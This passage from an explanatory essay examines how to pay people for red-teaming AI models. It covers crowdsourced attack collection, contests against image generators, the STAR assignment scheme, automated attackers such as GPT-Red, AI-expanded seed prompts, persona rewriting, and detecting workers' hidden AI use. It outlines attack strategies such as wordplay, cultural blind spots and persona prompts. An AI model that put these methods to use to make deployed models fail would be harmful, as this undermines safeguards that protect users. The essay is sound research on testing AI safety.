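The harms were also unevenly spread. Participants reported sexual content in 55% of their submissions, stereotypes in 27%, violence in 21% and hate symbols or harassment in 2%. At least three validators agreed on sexual content in 769 pictures, violence in 214 and stereotypes in only 3, although participants had reported stereotypes in 407. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype.

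Overall, about 31% of submissions had a prompt that most validators considered safe and a picture that most did not. Points depended on validators' agreement, so submitting stereotypes was probably a poor way to win. A bonus of 0.05 for covering more kinds of harm could hardly offset that.

Participants in the contest found kinds of attack that weren't on the organisers' list, including wordplay and prompts that exploited the models' poor knowledge of some religions and cultures. The contest had no comparison group without the creativity score, so participants might have found these attacks without it.

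### Giving workers a rule to contradict

A requester can also tell people where to look. Vandenhof and Law wrote a program that summarised a text classifier's confident predictions as short rules. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad". A Mechanical Turk worker then saw a review that fitted the rule and had to edit it until it was negative but still fitted the rule. For example, the edited review could say "The best part was leaving early", which is negative but contains "best" and not "bad".

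The method was tested on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. In each case, a group of similar examples had been removed from the training data so that the classifier would have a gap for the method to find. The method scored 32% to 69% higher than the search algorithm by Lakkaraju and colleagues, measured by confident errors found minus costs.

The rules seem to have caused much of the gain. Workers who edited examples without seeing a rule did far worse on the food reviews and text messages. The rules didn't help much on the film reviews, where they described the classifier's confident predictions less accurately.

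Vandenhof and Law didn't measure variety, and their score gives full credit for an error even if people have already found many similar ones. But picking rules at random worked about as well as favouring the most productive ones, so a requester who wants variety may be able to spread workers across many rules with little loss. Their classifier was a simple one based on which words appear in a text. Getting such rules for a large language model would be difficult, because its behaviour is much harder to summarise that way.

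### Banning the obvious words

Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, stopped workers from using the most obvious words. The workers rephrased requests to a digital assistant, such as "What is the capital of Florida?" After each round, a program identified the words that most strongly indicated each type of request, and in the next round software rejected any answer that contained one. A worker who couldn't use "capital" asked for Florida's "seat of government" instead.

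Workers earned a flat 5 cents per paraphrase, with nothing extra for variety. In one dataset, banning six words from the paraphrases raised the number of different words from 946 to 1,345. The bans also lowered BERT's accuracy on them. Banning two words lowered it by a median of about 9 percentage points across five datasets, and banning six lowered it from 88% to 51% on the worst-affected dataset.

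Some of that extra difficulty is artificial. One worker who couldn't mention tires asked "when do i need new shoes on my car?" The researchers checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but noticed that banning more words sometimes led to odder sentences. They suggested that two banned words might be enough.

They also compared the bans with another way of getting variety, which uses the most unusual paraphrases from one round as prompts for the next. The table shows how accurately BERT identified the type of request. The mixed training set was the same size as the others.

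| Training data | Ordinary test | Test from unusual prompts | Test with banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrases | 99.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Unusual prompts | 98.7% | 98.4% | 80.9% |
| Banned words | 99.0% | 89.7% | 97.6% |
| Mixture of all three | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

Training on data written under the bans barely lowered scores on the ordinary test, unlike training only on questions that had fooled a model. Each method addressed a weakness that the other left, so a requester probably gains more from using both than from using either one more intensively. However, the tests were built with the same collection methods, so they don't show how the models would handle real users.

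According to *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024), earlier crowdsourcing studies found that banned words, suggested words and unusual prompts all increased variety and produced better models. In that title, "incentives" refers to instructions rather than payments.

### Assigning the target

Red-teamers usually choose what to attack. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) instead gave each person a randomly generated assignment. The assignment specified a rule from the model's safety policy to break, how aggressive to be, and a setting, such as entertainment or a search for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a demographic group, such as Black women. People still chose their own topic. The 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and earned a living wage.

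The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the assigned groups, except where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. This spread let them find a pattern that open-ended attacks could easily miss. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender made a significant difference on its own.

To compare coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from their own data, Anthropic's red-team dataset and a DEF CON event, along with conversations that real users had flagged. They used a program to sort all the conversations into 20 topics, and they concluded that assignments gave them more control without making the attacks more clustered.

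Their counts support the point about control better than the one about clustering. The three most common topics made up 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR's top three were gender bias, racism and medical questions, which the instructions were designed to elicit. The comparison is rough because the projects also used different models and people.

Assignments also can't cover a problem that nobody put on the list. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations real users flagged, but only about 1% of STAR's.

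Weidinger and colleagues report that the assignments didn't raise the cost of collecting the data. They didn't compare success rates with those of a group that chose its own targets, and they warn that such instructions may make it harder for experts to use their skills.

The results also depended on who judged the conversations. Judges from the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other judges.

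### Does pay add anything?

The best evidence on combining money with constraints comes from *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The study divided Mechanical Turk workers into three groups with similar scores on a writing test. Over five weekly rounds, 99 people wrote statements for natural language inference, without trying to fool a model. One group worked in the usual way.

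For the other two groups, linguists studied the statements after each round and banned words that gave away the answer, such as "never" in statements that contradicted the text. They also offered an optional challenge with each task, such as writing a statement that reused none of the text's nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Workers earned 5 to 10 cents for each statement for which they reported trying the challenge. One of these groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom, but this made no measurable difference to the data.

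The linguists' changes increased the variety of words in later rounds and weakened the artifacts. Models also scored about 5 percentage points lower on the resulting test questions. Validators confirmed 90% and 91% of the original labels in the linguists' groups, compared with 94% in the ordinary group. The researchers tested models only on examples with a label that most people agreed on, so bad labels don't explain the lower model scores.

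Training on the more varied data didn't make models more accurate on outside datasets, whether standard or adversarial. It did help on some questions designed to catch models that rely on words shared by the two sentences, a weakness that the linguists had noticed and several of the challenges had targeted.

The bonuses raised the average cost per example by only about 4%. With expert linguists, whose time was valued at $40 an hour, the total cost per example was 31% higher than in the ordinary group, or 59% higher with the chatroom.

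Workers tried only 29% of the challenges, or 21% in the group with the chatroom, and generally preferred concrete ones to abstract ones. The low rate isn't surprising, since at about $16 an hour, a 5-cent bonus pays for 11 seconds of extra work. More than half of the workers in these groups said they would have tried more challenges for more money, but workers who want higher pay have an obvious reason to say this.

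This design can't isolate the effect of the bonuses, because the same workers had both the bans and the paid challenges. The study needed another group with the same bans and challenges but no bonuses. CommonsenseQA 2.0 likewise can't separate the effect of its points from that of its suggested phrases.

The banned-word experiments and STAR show that constraints can change what people write without a bonus for variety. If software rejects every answer with a banned word, workers have to comply to be paid, so a bonus would add little. A bonus is more likely to help when a constraint has to be optional because it doesn't suit every example. It may also help when workers know about a weakness the requester hasn't thought of.

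No published study appears to have tested a diversity bonus by randomly assigning it to some of the people trying to make a model fail. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet applied an incentive like Beat the Machine's to human red-teaming of generative AI. Recent work hasn't clearly filled the gap. Feffer and colleagues' November 2026 review lists no incentive that pays for variety. The bounties in *IH-Challenge* rewarded success, and Clymer and colleagues suggest recruiting a wider range of people to get a wider range of attacks.

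A direct test would need four versions of the same task, with and without assigned targets and, in each case, with and without a diversity bonus. Average pay should be the same in all four, so that any effect of the bonus isn't due to higher pay. Judges who don't know which version produced a failure would then count the distinct, valid failures from each.

Cost may be one reason nobody has published such a test. If the bonus shrinks when anyone on a team repeats a failure, the members affect one another's choices, so each team counts as only one observation. Ten teams of 20 people for each version, working four hours at $15 an hour, would cost $48,000 before validation, which is close to the cost of the whole trial by Kaushik and colleagues. Researchers could run a much smaller trial if they compared each worker only with their own earlier submissions, because they could then assign people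 individually. But that trial couldn't test a bonus that discourages people from repeating one another's discoveries.

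## What should people be paid for when AI can write the attacks?

Most of these schemes pay people to write attacks, but AI models can now write them too. A requester can get a thousand variations on a known failure for little more than the cost of computing, and so has less reason to pay a person to write another.

### How much AI already writes

Most published research on red-teaming now concerns automated attacks. In the review by Feffer and colleagues, works on automated methods outnumbered those on exercises with people by five to one. Datasets have changed more slowly. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. AI wrote all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 released since 2023. The review ends in December 2024, so the share may well be higher now. Both reviews count publications or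 datasets rather than attacks.

People still supply much of the starting material. Of the 59 datasets that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their examples from older ones. For *SSP-Bench* (2026), an AI model analyzed earlier red-team data and reports of real incidents, then wrote new prompts on the same harms. Its instructions limited each prompt to three sentences, because real users "type concise requests, not essays".

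AI-written attacks also serve directly as training data. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for each valid failure it caused and the defending models for resisting, then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, but it argued that exercises with people take too long and can't produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs.

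### Comparing success rates

GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of scenarios that were new to it, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This suggests that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts or hours each side had, so the cost of each success is unknown. Training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of the largest runs OpenAI uses to refine its models. A company that has already paid for that training can produce more attacks cheaply, but a small research group may still find it cheaper to hire people.

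*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 people who tried up to 30 challenges on a public website. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as those who used automation.

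The users chose their own methods, and those who could write a program to attack a model were probably more skilled and more persistent. The researchers also had to guess who had used automation. They first counted any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, a group that would include many people who soon gave up. They later used two AI judges, one of which classified 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

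Averages can also understate what the best people can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners and people who submit spam, which lowers the average human success rate. Automated methods often make far more attempts, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean they find fewer failures.

Human and AI attack strategies can work well together. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that succeeded 75% of the time using only human strategies and 78% using only its own. With both, it succeeded 82% or 86% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

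### Growing new prompts from human ones

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested how far AI could extend human work. They chose 1,000 seed prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, the contest on image generators, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They also identified seven general strategies in the participants' notes.

Four language models each wrote five variations for every combination of seed and strategy. From each group of 20, a program selected four that differed widely from one another. The models refused some requests, so this produced 27,650 prompts instead of the full 28,000. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while the contests that supplied the seeds had taken months.

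The researchers compared this set with the human seeds and with two smaller AI sets. Three automatic classifiers checked the pictures.

| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Flagged for nudity | Flagged by a sexual-content filter | Flagged by a broader classifier | Different places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| AI with seeds only | About 1,000 | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
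| AI with strategies only | 1,050 | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| AI with both | 27,650 | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

A set 28 times as large will naturally name more places, so the jump from 58 to 535 overstates the gain. Quaye and colleagues also calculated Shannon entropy, which takes account of how evenly the mentions are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to place i. The score was 5.28 for the human prompts, equivalent to spreading the mentions evenly over about 39 places, and 7.48 for the combined set, equivalent to about 179 places. AI named more places even when the sets were about the same size. But one of the seven strategies was to change the place, so the combined set partly reflects what the models had been told to vary, and new place names don't necessarily expose new weaknesses.

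The success rates are harder to interpret. The nudity classifier flagged fewer pictures from the combined set than from the human one, while the sexual-content filter flagged more than twice as many. One human prompt, "Friday Prayers", produced pictures showing only Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services. Neither classifier can recognise a stereotype like this, so a person has to notice it, but the researchers relied on classifiers to judge the new pictures.

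Quaye and colleagues warned that a narrow set of seeds could lead AI to repeat its biases instead of finding new weaknesses. *AutoRed* (2025) similarly found that other automated methods produced prompts close in meaning to the ones they started from. If a requester can turn each seed into 28 prompts, a seed from a culture or subject that the other seeds don't cover is worth much more than another familiar one.

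### Imitating other people

Requesters can also ask AI to write as someone else. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. This raised the success rate while keeping the prompts varied. An earlier version (2025) cautioned that the personas were far from real expertise and experience, and were sometimes stereotypes.

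In the 2026 study, 11 industry practitioners could also write their own personas and edit the AI's suggestions. Even suggestions they didn't follow closely gave them ideas, so AI may help people search more widely as well as faster.

AI writing can also leave its own artifacts. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared adversarial attacks that people and language models made by rewriting truthful and deceptive statements. The models' rewrites raised a score for tone by an average of 15.3 points, while people's lowered it by about one. A model trained on such rewrites could learn to recognise the tone instead of the deception.

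### Assistants that suggest questions

Before chatbots were common, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo et al.) tested sharing the writing between people and AI. Some workers had an assistant that suggested questions about a passage, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Some versions of the assistant also suggested the answer to highlight. The table compares workers who had no assistant with two of the best groups that had one. All the workers compared earned a bonus for verified failures.

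| Help for workers | Median time per question | Verified fooling rate | Time per verified failure | Trained model's score on outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes | 58.8 |
| Fastest assistant | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 16 minutes | 55.9 |
| Assistant that favoured questions the target got wrong | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes | 55.2 |

At $15 an hour, the labour cost of each verified failure would fall from about $20 to $2.80. But the extra failures didn't improve the data for every purpose, which a requester who looked only at the fooling rate would miss. Training on questions from the fastest group raised the score on questions that had fooled BERT from 34.2 to 40.3. On the outside datasets, however, none of the 15 assisted groups that faced a model matched the unassisted one.

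Another group of workers had no live model to beat and no bonus, but their assistant favoured questions that the target model got wrong. Their verified fooling rate was 4.02%, more than twice that of the unassisted workers who could earn a bonus. In this experiment, suggesting such questions raised the fooling rate more than the bonus and a live model did together.

### Workers who use AI without saying so

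Workers can now use their own AI assistants, and the requester may never know. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used language models to judge whether people had answered open-ended questions with AI in seven surveys. The best detector flagged an average of 31% of answers in three surveys conducted after ChatGPT's release, but it also flagged 6% in four surveys from 2021, when almost nobody could have used such a tool.

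If the detector caught every AI answer and made false accusations at the same rate in both periods, the true share in the later surveys would be

(0.3055 − 0.0616) / (1 − 0.0616) = 26%

If it caught only 60% of AI answers, the share would be 45%. Nobody knows how many it caught, because the later surveys had no confirmed labels. The rate could also be quite different among people who write adversarial examples rather than answer surveys.

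Detectors can harm honest workers when pay depends on them. Two of the other models that Zhang and colleagues tested flagged more than 40% of the 2021 answers. Suppose 26 of 100 workers use AI, and a detector flags all of them along with 42% of the honest workers. It would flag 57 people, 31 of them wrongly.

A more cautious method compared each answer with answers that AI had written in advance. At the strictest setting, it flagged less than 0.5% of the older answers and 2% to 3% of the newer ones. If a quarter of the newer answers came from AI, this method missed most of the AI-written ones.

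A fooling bonus makes automation more tempting. Suppose a worker submits ten AI-written questions a minute and 2% of them fool the model. If each question earns $0.15 in base pay and each success earns a $0.15 bonus, as in the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, the worker makes $1.53 a minute, almost all of it base pay. The worker in the earlier example, who used a known trick by hand, made $0.48 a minute. Paying only for failures wouldn't solve the problem if the worker can run a program that keeps trying questions against the target model. At $0.15 per failure, a worker whose program found one a minute would make $72 in eight hours for almost no work.

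If the worker's AI learned from data similar to the target's, it may also overlook the same subjects. It may even repeat the target's mistake in the answer key, so a wrong answer counts as correct.

Santy and colleagues see undisclosed AI use as another reason to design tasks that people enjoy instead of policing workers aggressively. Enjoyable tasks could reduce careless shortcuts, but workers motivated by the bonus will still have a reason to automate.

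### What is still worth buying

Suppose an automated attack costs a tenth of a cent and one in fifty appears to succeed. Each apparent failure then costs 5 cents to produce, compared with 40 cents when a worker used the known trick. If two validators each spend 30 seconds checking it at $15 an hour, that adds 25 cents. If they confirm half of the apparent failures, each confirmed failure costs 60 cents, of which 50 cents pays for the validators' judgement.

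At those prices, a requester with $1,000 could buy 500 confirmed failures of known kinds for $300. The remaining $700 would pay for about 47 hours of searching for failures the automated attacker had missed. Spending that $700 on a flat bonus for every failure would mostly buy the same known kinds at a higher price.

Requesters could direct the search by running the automated attacker first, publishing the kinds of failure it finds, and paying people only for valid failures of other kinds. Ipeirotis's three-level reward similarly paid most for confident errors that a second model couldn't predict. Whether workers use AI matters less under this rule, because the requester still gets something new if their tools find a useful failure that the requester's tools missed. Prices would have to stay fixed for a stated period, because otherwise a better automated attacker could suddenly make weeks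 of someone's work worthless.

Software security is moving in this direction, according to Kara Sprague, chief executive of the bug bounty company HackerOne. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview in which she expects routine findings to pay less and doubts that adding similar AI models would bring the variety that different people do. HackerOne still pays for valid findings when researchers use AI, and its payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Sprague has an interest in this view because her company's income depends on human researchers, but the rise in payouts suggests that AI hasn't yet removed the demand for their work.

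Expert judgement is also worth paying for. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker whose successes were judged by software. Its developers would have preferred human judges, but telling whether some replies were really harmful took specialist knowledge. Microsoft is seeking such knowledge outside the company through an alliance with universities and regional experts, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

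People also have to decide what counts as a failure. For example, a small online community may welcome slang that a general filter would block. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a system that proposes test cases, while a person marks the wrong outputs and briefly explains why they are wrong. The system then writes similar cases for the person to label. In a study of 16 people, participants built larger and more varied test sets with this system than with a simpler tool. For this kind of work, a requester could pay for a clear explanation that also applies to new cases, rather than for the number of cases.

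### The case for human attempts

Some researchers would object that AI attacks, however cheap or varied, are a poor guide to how real people will use a model, which is what a requester needs to know. The best evidence for this objection comes from tests in which AI models play ordinary customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI simulators as they worked through customer tasks with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a more uniform style and showed little realistic frustration, which made agents look more successful than they were with people.

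*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers exposed different failures than the people did. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that relied on them could miss problems that particularly affect those customers.

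This is a strong argument for keeping people in the process, but a weaker one for paying them bonuses when they fool the model. Neither study asked people to attack a model, and workers who earn money for making a model fail don't behave like ordinary customers either. In the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues, requests for advice were common in conversations flagged by real users and rare in those from paid red-teamers. Criminals can use AI to write their attacks, so automated attacks may be the more realistic test of a model's defences against them.

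A requester who wants to learn how people ordinarily use a model would do better to recruit people who resemble its users, give them everyday tasks and pay them for their time. Undisclosed AI use is most damaging here, because the requester is paying to see what people themselves would write.
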